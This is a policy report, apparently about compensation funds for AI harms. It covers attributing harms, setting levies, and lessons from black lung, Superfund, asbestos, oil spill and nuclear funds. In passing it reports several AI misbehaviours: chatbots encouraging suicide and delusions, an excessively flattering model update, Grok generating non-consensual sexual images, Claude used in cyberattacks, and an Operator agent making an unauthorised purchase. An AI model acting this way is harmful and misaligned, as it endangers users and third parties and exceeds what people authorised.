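A log can also show when a problem began. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived in hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages on her phone, starting three months earlier, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept, so doctors also looked for a physical cause. The log could not show whether the chatbot, an infection or lack of sleep had made her ill.

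Adam Raine's case has the same gap. In their complaint, his family counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam. OpenAI counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT referred him to help. Both sides took their numbers from the same conversations but disagree about the cause of his death.

Logs may also be missing or hard to obtain. Users can delete conversations, and OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may keep no record. Even when a log exists, a family may need a court order to see it.

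### Where AI is harder than tobacco

Old studies of smokers still apply to new patients, but chatbots change within months. On OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the October version did so 92% of the time. A relative risk measured among users of the August version would probably be too high for users of the October version.

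A short-lived fault is even harder to study. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms in their reports began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it also let ChatGPT remember users' earlier conversations. These changes may have contributed to the harms, though growing use could also explain the timing. OpenAI withdrew the faulty update within days, far too soon for researchers to recruit and follow a group of users.

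Many people also use several chatbots. A person who asks one for homework help, another for companionship and a third for medical advice has logs at three companies. If all three pay into a common fund, its administrators do not need to decide whose product did the damage unless the fund charges each company according to the harm it causes.

Misuse by other people is another complication, because the victim of a fake image or a cloned voice may never have used an AI product. Passive smoking also harms people who do not smoke, but smokers do not choose whom they harm.

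A chatbot that harms some users may protect others, which cigarettes seldom do. Suppose that 1,000 of a million distressed people would attempt suicide without a chatbot. If chatbots talk 60 of them out of it and push 40 other people into it, the number of attempts falls to 980. The relative risk is then 0.98, and the usual formula for the probability of causation gives zero. A fund that relied on population figures would pay nobody, although chatbots had driven 40 people to attempt suicide. The fund could identify those 40 only by examining individual conversations, and even a log in which the chatbot encouraged suicide would leave doubt about what the person would have done otherwise.

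### Dangerous medical advice

Medical advice is easier to connect to an injury than a long emotional conversation, because the harmful instruction is often specific. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Neurologists know how the risk of seizures rises when a patient stops such a drug. If the chat log contains the schedule and her medical records show that she followed it, the parties would still dispute why she wanted to stop.

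Harm from delayed care is harder to judge. A Florida pastor says he put off seeing a doctor because of ChatGPT's advice until he suffered a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. People put off seeing doctors for many reasons, so an expert would have to estimate when he would have gone without that advice and whether treatment then would have prevented the clot.

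### Fraud and fake sexual images

A fraud victim can prove the loss with a bank statement but usually cannot identify the AI system. A phone call in a cloned voice does not reveal which software made the voice, and the criminal is often abroad. For 2025, the FBI's internet crime centre counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $890 million, or 4% of the roughly $21 billion in total reported losses.

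The count depends on whether victims noticed the AI. When Sarah Barrington and colleagues tested listeners in 2025, people recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A well-written email offers even fewer clues, so the real share could be well above 4%. But criminals would have stolen some of the money without AI, so even a perfect count would overstate the losses AI added. If a fund paid only for AI fraud, victims would have a reason to say that the caller sounded like a machine, and nobody could check whether that was true.

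Fake sexual images are much easier to attribute when one company both runs the image generator and publishes the results. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the images in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women shown in such images, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

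The background rate hardly matters in these cases. People made fake nudes before AI, but each image is itself evidence of harm, and the harm begins as soon as others see it. Thorn, a child protection charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude of them. Tracing such an image to a particular system can be difficult, since a victim may know which classmate made it without knowing which app he used. If the fund only requires proof that an AI generator made the image, a forensic examiner could often provide it.

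### Vehicles and medical devices

A car crash has a known victim, place and time, and an automated car records what its software was doing. US regulators have required companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The background rate is also unusually well measured, because police have counted human drivers' crashes for decades. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with human driving in the same cities, and reported that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

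A person hit by a Waymo car has a clear claim even if the cars have spared many others. The crash itself shows the cause, so nobody needs to estimate a relative risk. With chatbots, a net benefit across the population can hide harm to some people.

Crashes are harder to attribute when software and a human share control. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot system and had looked away to find his phone. With punitive damages, Tesla's share of the award came to about $243 million. The family's lawyers relied on data that a specialist they hired had recovered from the car's computer. Xiao and colleagues noted that in an earlier case Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. A no-fault fund would not need to divide the blame, but it would need the data from someone other than the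 company.

With medical devices, the record usually shows which product a doctor used, but not what the doctor would have done without it. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues found in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had been recalled a total of 182 times. A recall shows that something was wrong with the product, but not how many patients were injured.

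Trials can supply the missing comparison. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Over the next two years, about 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that screening had missed, compared with 1.76 in the other group. A woman whose cancer was missed with AI support therefore cannot use these rates to show that AI delayed her diagnosis. An independent radiologist would have to judge from her scan whether most radiologists would have seen the tumour.

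### Wrongful automated decisions

When an organisation makes decisions by computer, it usually has a list of the people it decided about. Through its automated Robodebt scheme, Australia's government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion in welfare debts from more than 400,000 people. The scheme used simple averaging, not machine learning. The government could identify the victims from its own files and refund the exact sums. The correct decision was also easy to work out, because the law set out what each person was entitled to. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

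Private companies have paid in similar circumstances. Among the incidents that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, a background-checking company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by inaccurate reports, and DoorDash paid $2.5 million over misleading tipping practices. But only 65 of the 1,060 incidents studied (6.13%) led to compensation. AI companies provided it in 53 of those 65, either voluntarily or as a result of lawsuits. Legal action had begun in 176 incidents, though some cases were still unresolved.

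Discretionary decisions are harder to correct. Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for one job and a biased screening program rejects 50 of them. Each of the 50 has lost a 1% chance of the job, worth about $600 if the first year's pay is $60,000. The bias is clear across thousands of applications, but no rejected applicant can show that she would have been hired. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed older applicants to proceed together against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates. A group claim avoids having to prove each case, and a fund could do the same by paying small fixed sums.

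### Cyberattacks

Attributing a cyberattack to AI depends largely on whose model the attacker used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Because the company had the logs, it could estimate that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The victims would probably have seen an intrusion on their own systems, but little evidence of what had carried it out. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else would have had a record of what the model did.

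Harm to individuals takes longer to appear. A thief may use a stolen identity number years after a breach, by which time the number may have leaked several times. American organisations sent more than a billion breach notices in 2024, several for every resident. Victims of identity theft can seldom tell which breach was responsible, let alone whether a criminal used AI in it. A fund could pay a company's repair bill after an attack confirmed to have involved AI, but many such companies have insurance and can sue.

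### Job loss

Workers know at once when they lose their jobs, and their employers sometimes say AI is the reason. American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and attributed about 55,000 of them to AI, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. But executives may blame AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look modern, or leave it out to avoid upsetting staff. If a fund paid on the basis of employers' statements, both employers and workers would also have a reason to attribute job losses to AI.

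Studies of whole occupations don't rely on such statements. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. In August 2025 they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, and their later estimates have been higher. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI had almost no effect on average earnings or hours up to 2024. The results are compatible, because a fall in hiring can hurt new entrants while average earnings barely change.

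Even if the American estimate is exactly right, most of the victims are people who were never hired. The estimate implies that 13 of every 100 junior jobs that would have existed are missing, and nobody can say which graduates would have held them. A sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 also reduced hiring in technology, independently of AI. A retraining scheme open to anyone in an affected occupation would not need to identify individual victims, but it would also help many people whom AI did not displace.

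### Damage to shared information

Some harms have no individual victims. In October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers by AI assistants to questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45% of them. The same month, the foundation that runs Wikipedia reported that human visits had fallen about 8% in a year, partly because search engines and chatbots now answer questions directly. It fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors.

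The 45% is an error rate, and the study did not measure how the errors affected what readers believed or did. Newspapers and websites also made mistakes before AI, but nobody graded them the same way, so the increase is unknown. If public knowledge gets worse over ten years, almost everyone loses a little and no one has a claim that an administrator could check. Money for this harm could go to public broadcasters or fact-checkers rather than to individuals.

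### How the harms compare

| Harm | Victim | AI system | Background rate | Latency | Scope for individual payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and delusions | Usually known | Often known from logs | Poorly known among users | Weeks to months | Severe cases, after expert review of logs |
| Dangerous medical advice | Known | Known if the log survives | Known for many treatments | Days to months | Good when the advice was specific |
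| Fraud | Known | Rarely known | Known for all fraud, not for the part due to AI | Hours to weeks | Poor, unless the fund covers all fraud |
| Fake sexual images | Known once discovered | Known for public generators, often not for apps | Hardly matters | Hours to months | Good |
| Vehicle crashes | Known | Known | Well known | None | Very good |
| Errors by medical devices | Known once diagnosed | Usually known | Known where trials exist | Days to years | Fair, after expert review |
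| Wrongful benefit, debt or credit decisions | On file | Known to the organisation | Correct decision can be worked out | Weeks to years | Very good |
| Biased hiring decisions | On file | Often known | Known for groups | Weeks to years | Small fixed sums |
| Cyberattacks | Companies known, individuals often not | Known only if a provider has logs | Poorly known | Days for companies, years for individuals | Fair for companies, poor for individuals |
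| Job loss | Dismissed staff known, people not hired unknown | Seldom one system | Disputed | Months to years | Poor |
| Damage to shared information | Everyone | Many at once | Unknown | Years | None |

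## Setting the rate and staying solvent when claims come late

A fund that can identify the victims still has to decide how much to charge. Economists tried to derive the charge for cigarettes from what smoking costs other people, and their estimates ranged from a subsidy to a tax of several dollars a pack.

### What a pack of cigarettes costs other people

In 1993 President Clinton proposed raising the federal cigarette tax by 75 cents a pack, to 99 cents, to help pay for universal health care. Gravelle and Zimmerman (1994), economists at the Congressional Research Service, asked whether the harm smokers do to others justified the increase. They started from a study by Willard Manning and colleagues that tracked costs over a smoker's lifetime.

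In 1986 prices, each pack of cigarettes cost other people 43 cents. Medical care that insurance pools shared made up 26 cents, lost taxes on the earnings of smokers who died early made up 9 cents, and life insurance, fires and sick leave made up the rest. But smokers who died early also collected less from their pensions, which saved others 24 cents a pack, and spent less time in nursing homes, which saved 3 cents. After rounding, the net cost was 15 cents. Gravelle and Zimmerman updated this to 33 cents in 1995 prices, when smokers were already paying an average of 50 cents a pack in federal and state taxes.

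The highest estimate for smoking would have justified the existing taxes and some or all of the increase, while the lowest showed smokers saving other people money. The same approach supported a higher tax on alcohol, because drinking cost others at least 68 cents an ounce on net, compared with federal taxes of about 8 to 21 cents.

In *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, Viscusi (1994) reworked the Manning figures and found that the result depended heavily on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and savings. Much of the extra medical spending comes before smokers turn 65, while the pension savings come later, so a higher rate shrinks the savings more than the costs.

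| Discount rate | Net cost to others per pack, 1993 |
|---|---|
| 0% | −$1.63 |
| 3% | −$0.30 |
| 5% | +$0.32 |

At the 3% discount rate Viscusi preferred, smokers' extra medical care cost 55 cents a pack, and the pensions they died too early to collect saved $1.19. He wrote that, taken at face value, these figures implied that the government should subsidise smoking. They left out second-hand smoke, whose cost he considered highly uncertain, but he concluded that existing taxes were high enough even with it included.

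Much of the remaining dispute is about harm within families. Evans, Ringel and Stech put the cost of smoking by mothers at 42 to 72 cents a pack, which most estimates omit. Many economists treat harm within a family as the smoker's own cost, assuming that parents already take it into account, but that is a strong assumption when the person harmed is a newborn.

The largest cost of smoking falls on smokers themselves. Jonathan Gruber, an economist at MIT, wrote in the policy magazine Regulation (2002) that the years of life a smoker loses are worth about $35 per pack. He and Botond Koszegi based this on a loss of six years and a value of $7 million per life. In the standard economic model, this cost does not justify a tax, because an informed smoker has accepted the risk. Viscusi cited surveys in which people overestimated the danger of lung cancer.

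Gruber bases his argument on smokers' failure to quit. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% quit. If people keep planning to quit and putting it off, a tax helps them do what they already want to do. Gruber and Koszegi calculated that the tax should be $1 to $2 a pack for mild self-control problems and $5 to $10 for severe ones, on top of any charge for harm to others. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan also found that smokers in the United States and Canada reported being happier after cigarette taxes rose, which the standard model does not predict.

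The rate for a compensation fund depends on what the fund promises to pay as well as on how much harm the product does. A fund that paid smokers' medical bills would need Viscusi's 55 cents a pack, with no deduction for pension savings, because those go to pension schemes. A fund that paid for lost life in full would need $35 a pack, or $840 billion a year at the 1997 sales volume of about 24 billion packs. No levy on a $2 pack could raise that much.

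### Why AI has no comparable estimate

Manning and colleagues could compare people who had smoked for decades with people who never had, and they knew roughly how many packs the smokers had bought. No one has yet used a chatbot for decades, and the models people used two years ago have mostly been replaced. The same number of tokens can also carry very different risks, so even a reliable estimate of the total harm would not give a sensible cost per token.

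Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the probability and severity of many AI risks are unknown. The economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, as opposed to risk, which has measurable odds. Insurers need measurable odds to set a premium. They are testing policies for narrower losses, such as the financial damage from a chatbot's false statements, and those premiums could provide a first estimate of that type of harm. But a liability insurer's costs include only harms for which someone can make a company pay, and a fund would exist largely to cover the others.

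A legislature would therefore have to start with a rate, such as 1% of revenue, chosen for other reasons, and correct it as claims arrived. The longer claims take to arrive, the harder it would be to correct the rate in time.

### Paying claims as they arrive, or saving for them

Suppose each unit sold causes claims that cost *c* on average and arrive *L* years after the sale, and that sales grow at a continuous yearly rate *g*.

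The fund can pay this year's claims out of this year's levy. Those claims come from units sold *L* years ago, when sales were smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), so the levy per unit is:

c × e^(−gL)

Or the fund can save for the claims in advance. Money invested at a return *r* grows by a factor of e^(rL) before the claim arrives, so the levy per unit is:

c × e^(−rL)

The table shows the levy for each $1 of eventual claims, with savings earning 3% a year.

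| Sales | Delay | Levy that covers current claims | Levy saved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 5 years | $0.03 | $0.86 |
| Level | 5 years | $1.00 | $0.86 |
| Shrinking 10% a year | 5 years | $1.65 | $0.86 |
| Shrinking 10% a year | 30 years | $20.09 | $0.41 |

If each unit sold leads to $1 in claims five years later and sales double every year, today's claims come from a market that was 1/32 of its present size, so a levy of about 3 cents per unit covers them. If sales then level off, claims keep doubling for five more years. The levy has to rise to 6 cents, 13 cents, 25 cents, 50 cents and finally $1, a 32-fold increase after the industry has stopped growing.

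Once sales shrink, a levy set to cover current claims exceeds the harm each unit does, because the remaining customers also pay for harm from earlier sales. The last row resembles the cigarette market, where US shipments have recently fallen by about a tenth a year and the worst harms take decades to appear.

Saving in advance avoids this, but it requires knowing *c* before the claims arrive and allowing for rising costs. Gravelle and Zimmerman's 15 cents rose to 21 cents over nine years when they adjusted it for general inflation, but to 33 cents when they used medical prices for the health costs. A fund that pays for treatment should therefore set *r* to its investment return minus the growth in medical prices. If the two are equal, it has to save the full dollar.

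Saving during a boom also creates a visible surplus. If sales doubled every year, the fund would collect about 28 times as much as it paid out, and legislators facing a deficit might treat the difference as spare money, as many did with their states' tobacco payments.

### What a 1% levy would raise

A 1% levy on a company with about $50 billion in yearly revenue would raise about $500 million a year, enough to pay for about 1,300 awards at the vaccine programme's average of roughly $378,000. Raising the $11.66 billion that Meta guaranteed the states in its settlement would take about 23 years.

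Whether $500 million is enough depends on future claims. Suppose the company's revenue has doubled every year and now levels off at $50 billion. Its products cause harm worth 2% of revenue, twice the levy, and each claim arrives five years after the sale. The fund starts this year and earns 3% on its balance.

| Year | Levy | Claims | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $31 million | $0.47 billion |
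| 3 | $500 million | $125 million | $1.32 billion |
| 5 | $500 million | $500 million | $1.66 billion |
| 7 | $500 million | $1,000 million | $0.75 billion |
| 9 | $500 million | $1,000 million | Exhausted |

For five years the fund looks healthy. The company would probably use the growing balance to argue for a lower rate.

An administrator who knew the delay could see the problem in the first year. The $31 million in claims came from sales of about $1.6 billion five years earlier, so claims were about 2% of the sales that led to them. If she assumed a one-year delay, she would divide the claims by the previous year's $25 billion in sales, get about 0.125%, and conclude that the levy was eight times too high. An AI fund would need early studies of how long each harm takes to appear as much as studies of how common it is.

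### The black lung fund

The American fund for coal miners with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust, is the longest test of such a levy on a shrinking product. Congress created it in 1978 to pay disabled miners when nobody could identify a responsible company or the company did not pay. Its money comes mainly from a tax on coal sold in the United States, now $1.10 a ton from underground mines and 55 cents a ton from surface mines, capped at 4.4% of the price.

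The fund was short of money from the start because miners who had breathed dust for decades could claim immediately, but the tax had only just begun. According to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018), revenue covered less than 40% of benefits and running costs in the first three full years. In 1980 the fund collected $251 million and spent $726 million. It borrowed the difference from the Treasury, and during the 1980s it paid 6.5% to 13.9% interest. Congress doubled the tax from 1982, but interest still took up about half of revenue in 1985.

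From 1990 the tax usually covered benefits and running costs, and from 1979 to 2017 the fund collected more in total than it spent on them. But its debt passed $10 billion by 2008 because it kept borrowing to pay interest on earlier loans. At 10% interest, the 1980 shortfall of $475 million alone would grow to about $3.2 billion in 20 years.

In 2008 Congress forgave about $6.5 billion of the fund's debt and refinanced the rest at lower rates. Officials then projected that the fund would clear its debt by 2040. But US coal output fell from about 1.2 billion tons in 2008 to 728 million in 2016, and the tax brought in less than forecast. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* projects that in 2027 the fund will pay $115 million in benefits and $291 million in interest, and will need $4.24 billion in new short-term loans, mostly to repay the previous year's. Coal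 tax receipts are projected to cover administration and less than half of the benefits.

Rising claims explain little of this. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) reports that the number of people receiving benefits, from the fund or from mining companies, fell from nearly 57,000 in 2004 to about 22,500 in 2025. Future claims may be heavier. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026) cites federal findings that 32% of veteran underground miners in Central Appalachia now have black lung. That rate is more than 60% higher than in 2018, because miners now cut through more rock to reach thin seams and breathe in the toxic silica dust.

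The debt also affects miners' prospects of higher benefits. A miner without dependants gets $9,523 in 2026. *There's no excuse for not raising black lung benefits* (King, 2026) reports that when a miners' group asked Representative Hal Rogers of Kentucky to support higher payments, he replied with a warning about the fund's security. King, who works for the advocacy group Appalachian Voices, argues that coal companies should cover the cost. That was easier when the industry was bigger, and a coal industry representative told GAO in 2018 that even keeping the tax at its existing rate would burden companies while output was falling.

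Congress could have prevented much of the debt by paying for the backlog of old cases from general revenue in 1978 instead of lending the fund the money at interest. Legislators would face the same choice if an AI fund accepted claims for harm done before its levy began, though on a smaller scale because the industry is young.

### A levy that lapsed

Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, got most of its trust fund's receipts from taxes on crude oil, certain chemicals and corporate income until the end of 1995, when Congress let the taxes expire (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Polluted sites remained after the companies that had sold the chemicals stopped paying the tax. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Tax Legislation in the 117th Congress* (2021), the fund had spent the last of the tax money by the end of the 2003 fiscal year,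 and general taxpayers then provided most of the roughly $1.2 billion a year that Congress approved.

Congress later restored two of the three taxes. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 and runs until the end of 2031, according to The Tax Adviser. The oil tax returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, up from 9.7 cents, and has no end date, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (2025).

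E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* reports that about $1.2 billion was available in the 2024 fiscal year, less than half of the $2.5 billion forecast. Most of the gap came from the chemical taxes, which raised $473 million instead of almost $1.7 billion. Receipts for 2025 were about $1.6 billion, according to the quarterly figures in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund*. The 2024 forecast was this far off even though governments have tracked sales of oil and industrial chemicals for decades, so a first forecast for a tax on AI could easily be as inaccurate.

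### Asbestos trusts

Companies stopped selling asbestos long before most of its victims fell ill. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. By then, a levy on current sales would have raised almost nothing.

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Its reorganisation created a trust that took over the company's asbestos claims and began paying victims in 1988. Dozens of other companies have since set up similar trusts. These trusts have a fixed pool of assets and cannot tax anyone, so they stay solvent by paying only part of each claim.

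The trust's managers forecast all future claims, compare their total value with the trust's assets, and pay everyone the same percentage of their claim. For example, a trust with $1 billion in assets and $20 billion in expected claims pays 5%. If more people fall ill than expected, the trust lowers the percentage for everyone it has yet to pay.

The Manville trust at first paid claims in full. Its planners expected at most about 100,000 claims over its lifetime, but it received more than that within a few years and ran short of cash. In 1995 it began paying 10% of each claim's value, and in 2001 it cut the share to 5%. The share later rose to 7.5% and then fell back to about 5%. The trust's schedule values a mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so a patient paid at 5.1% receives $17,850. Victims who claimed in the first two years received many times more than people with the same disease who fell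 ill later.

The percentage system keeps early claims from using up the money for later ones, but it puts the whole cost of a bad forecast on the victims. With black lung, taxpayers have covered most of that cost, and miners have kept their benefits. An AI levy would also need a rule for who covers a shortfall. If the law promised fixed awards without such a rule, the decision would fall to whoever was in office when the money ran out.

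### Collecting after the event

A fund can also wait until harm happens and then bill the industry. The international funds for oil spills from tankers work mostly this way. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit. Above that, a fund that most maritime countries belong to raises the total available to about $280 million per spill (203 million special drawing rights, an international currency unit). Some countries have joined a further fund that raises the total to about $1 billion.

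The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. For a large spill, each pays in proportion to the oil it received in the year before the spill. A company therefore cannot reduce its bill by importing less afterwards, and nobody has to guess the rate in advance.

American nuclear law uses a similar method. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator of each nuclear power station carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, that makes a pool of about $16 billion. No accident has triggered these payments yet. Insurers paid the claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million.

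Collecting money only after harm occurs leaves no reserve for politicians to spend and no surplus if the harm never occurs. It also gives each nuclear operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants. But collecting the whole nuclear pool takes more than six years, and victims need money sooner, so someone has to lend it.

Billing companies after an accident suits sudden accidents in industries whose members will still be there to pay. Power companies run reactors for decades, and many can recover costs from customers who cannot switch suppliers. AI companies are younger, several make losses, and an accident bad enough to trigger the bill might also drive away their customers. For slow harms, each company's bill would have to be based on its sales in the years when victims were exposed, much as the oil funds base contributions on imports before the spill. That would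 be fairer than using current sales, but the fund could not collect from a company that had since closed.

### Companies that fail before the claims arrive

Coal companies may insure themselves against black lung claims if they show the Labor Department that they can pay. Three self-insured companies went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) found that they had posted $27.4 million in collateral against benefits estimated at $865 million, so the fund became responsible for nearly all of the benefits. Alpha Natural Resources, the largest, had posted $12 million against $494 million.

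The Department of Labor set the collateral without estimating future claims and did not regularly review whether the amount was still enough. It later acknowledged that most large operators had posted collateral covering fewer years of payments than smaller ones, presumably because large companies seemed safer. In 2023 it proposed requiring collateral equal to 120% of estimated liabilities (GAO, *Black Lung Benefits Program*, 2024). Perkins and colleagues report that the Trump administration has neither enforced nor kept the resulting 2024 rule. In September 2026 the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center objected to the department's looser replacement, warning that companies could shift more of their liabilities to the fund (Carter, *Advocates Urge Labor Department to Reject Rollback of Black Lung Self Insurance Protections*, 2026).

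In the earlier example, the AI company's sales in its first year in the fund and the four years before would lead to about $1.9 billion in claims not yet made. If the company closed at the end of that year, a fund that collected only for current claims would have no money to pay these later ones. Collateral of 3% of that amount, like the coal companies', would provide about $60 million. Collateral of 120% would provide $2.3 billion, but few new companies could post that much, and the rule would favour the largest ones.

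A levy saved in advance handles this better because the money leaves the company with each sale. But it cannot recover what a company should have paid before the levy began, or the shortfall from a rate set too low. The remaining companies or taxpayers would have to cover that shortfall, and companies that had behaved carefully would object to paying for a failed competitor.

### Losses larger than any fund

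Even the biggest pools are small compared with the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated compensation for the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster at about 9 trillion yen ($60 billion), nearly four times the American nuclear pool. That estimate excludes clean-up and reactor dismantling. The Japanese state had to provide the money first and is recovering it from the operator and other power companies over decades.

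Oil spill funds have reached their limits too. The tanker Prestige broke up off Spain in 2002, and the expected claims were so far above the limit that the international fund at first paid only 15% of each claimant's established loss. It later raised the share to 30%.

AI companies serve many customers with the same software, so one fault could harm millions of people at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. The $500 million annual levy would take nearly 11 years to raise that sum, and a 1% levy on several AI companies with combined revenue of $200 billion would still take almost three.

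Tran notes that governments often cover losses beyond what private insurers will accept, as they do for nuclear accidents. But she questions whether they should do so for AI, since the public benefit of many AI products is less clear than that of vaccines or electricity. A cap on payments would limit the public's exposure at the victims' expense. A capped fund could keep a separate reserve for ordinary claims, so that one disaster did not use up the money saved for people whose injuries had yet to appear.

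## Fund designs proposed for AI and the right to sue

Legal scholars and policy groups have proposed several funds for harm caused by AI, but governments have not yet adopted any. The designs differ most in whether victims can still sue. Some would pay only people who sign a release, a promise not to sue like the one the states gave the cigarette makers. Others would let victims keep their right to sue and would pay for harm that lawsuits cannot compensate.

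### Funds that would pay victims

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes a fund that the law professor Tracy Pearl proposed in 2018 for people hurt or killed in self-driving car crashes. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car sold, because both gain from the technology. The federal road safety agency would run the fund and pay full compensation for injuries and deaths, but nothing for damaged property. Carmakers could stay out, but those that joined would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs. Victims who accepted an award would give up the right to sue, but they could reject one they thought too low and go to court.

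A sales tax suits cars that people buy. Waymo keeps its driverless cars and sells rides in them, so the tax would have to fall on its purchases of vehicles. Even then, the tax would be a poor match for the risk. If a taxi drives 60,000 miles a year and a private car 12,000, the taxi exposes other people to five times as much driving for the same tax. A charge per mile would avoid this mismatch.

The Erdélyis' own proposal covers AI in general. They want "AI guarantee schemes" to pay when nobody could have foreseen the failure or the harm, or when a lawsuit would be too expensive or complex. Courts usually hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI failures are hard to foresee. In one experiment the Erdélyis cite, researchers trained a program to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood on snow, and the program learned to look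 for snow.

The proposal is modeled on deposit insurance, which repays customers when a bank fails. AI companies would have to join, since the safest ones would otherwise leave. Each sector would have its own fund, run by the agency that already regulates it. Companies would pay in advance, according to their risk, and neither taxpayers nor users would contribute. Victims who accepted an award would give up their lawsuits, as in Pearl's plan. They would lose more by this if their suit was winnable but expensive than if it was hopeless.

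The Erdélyis would also make some lawsuits harder to win. A well-known test of negligence, the Hand formula, treats a company as careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

P × L > B

A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. The Erdélyis would add U, the social value of AI, to B. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $300 million loss. The expected loss is $3 million, so skipping the safeguard is negligent. If the court also counts $5 million of social value, the company escapes liability. That makes sense if the safeguard would destroy the value, for example by delaying a useful product, but a court can already count such a delay as part of B. If the product would be just as valuable with the safeguard, adding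 U excuses the company for skipping a cheap precaution.

A design for a European fund, published in 2024, is narrower. It would pay for physical and mental injuries and deaths caused by "high-risk" systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes software for hiring, credit and medical devices. The system's provider would contribute, or the distributor if the provider was outside the EU. Victims would not have to show that the system was defective. One official would decide simple claims and a panel of three complex ones, using a list of injuries. The fund might then sue the company responsible to recover the money. But the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include companion chatbots, so the fund might not cover the deaths and delusions behind most of the private suits against OpenAI.

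In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) considers AI agents, which act for a user with little supervision. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission, despite OpenAI's safeguard against such purchases. A no-fault fund would have to check only that a loss had happened and fell into a listed category. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot scheme for financial agents that would cover unauthorised transactions above a minimum size.

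This is a sensible place to start because the bank statement proves the loss and the agent's log usually shows who caused it. There may also be a gap to fill. US rules protect bank customers from unauthorised transfers, but generally not from transfers by someone they gave access to, and a bank could argue that this includes an agent with saved login details.

### A fund that would pay governments

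*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes charging leading AI developers, and large companies that adopt AI quickly, for public spending to repair damage from AI. If AI caused a rise in cyberattacks, developers would pay part of the recovery costs. If it caused unemployment, the companies that had contributed most to it would help pay for benefits and retraining.

Frazier's model is a 2024 Vermont climate law that charges companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a share of the state's costs, whether or not they broke any rule. New York passed a similar law that December to raise $75 billion over 25 years.

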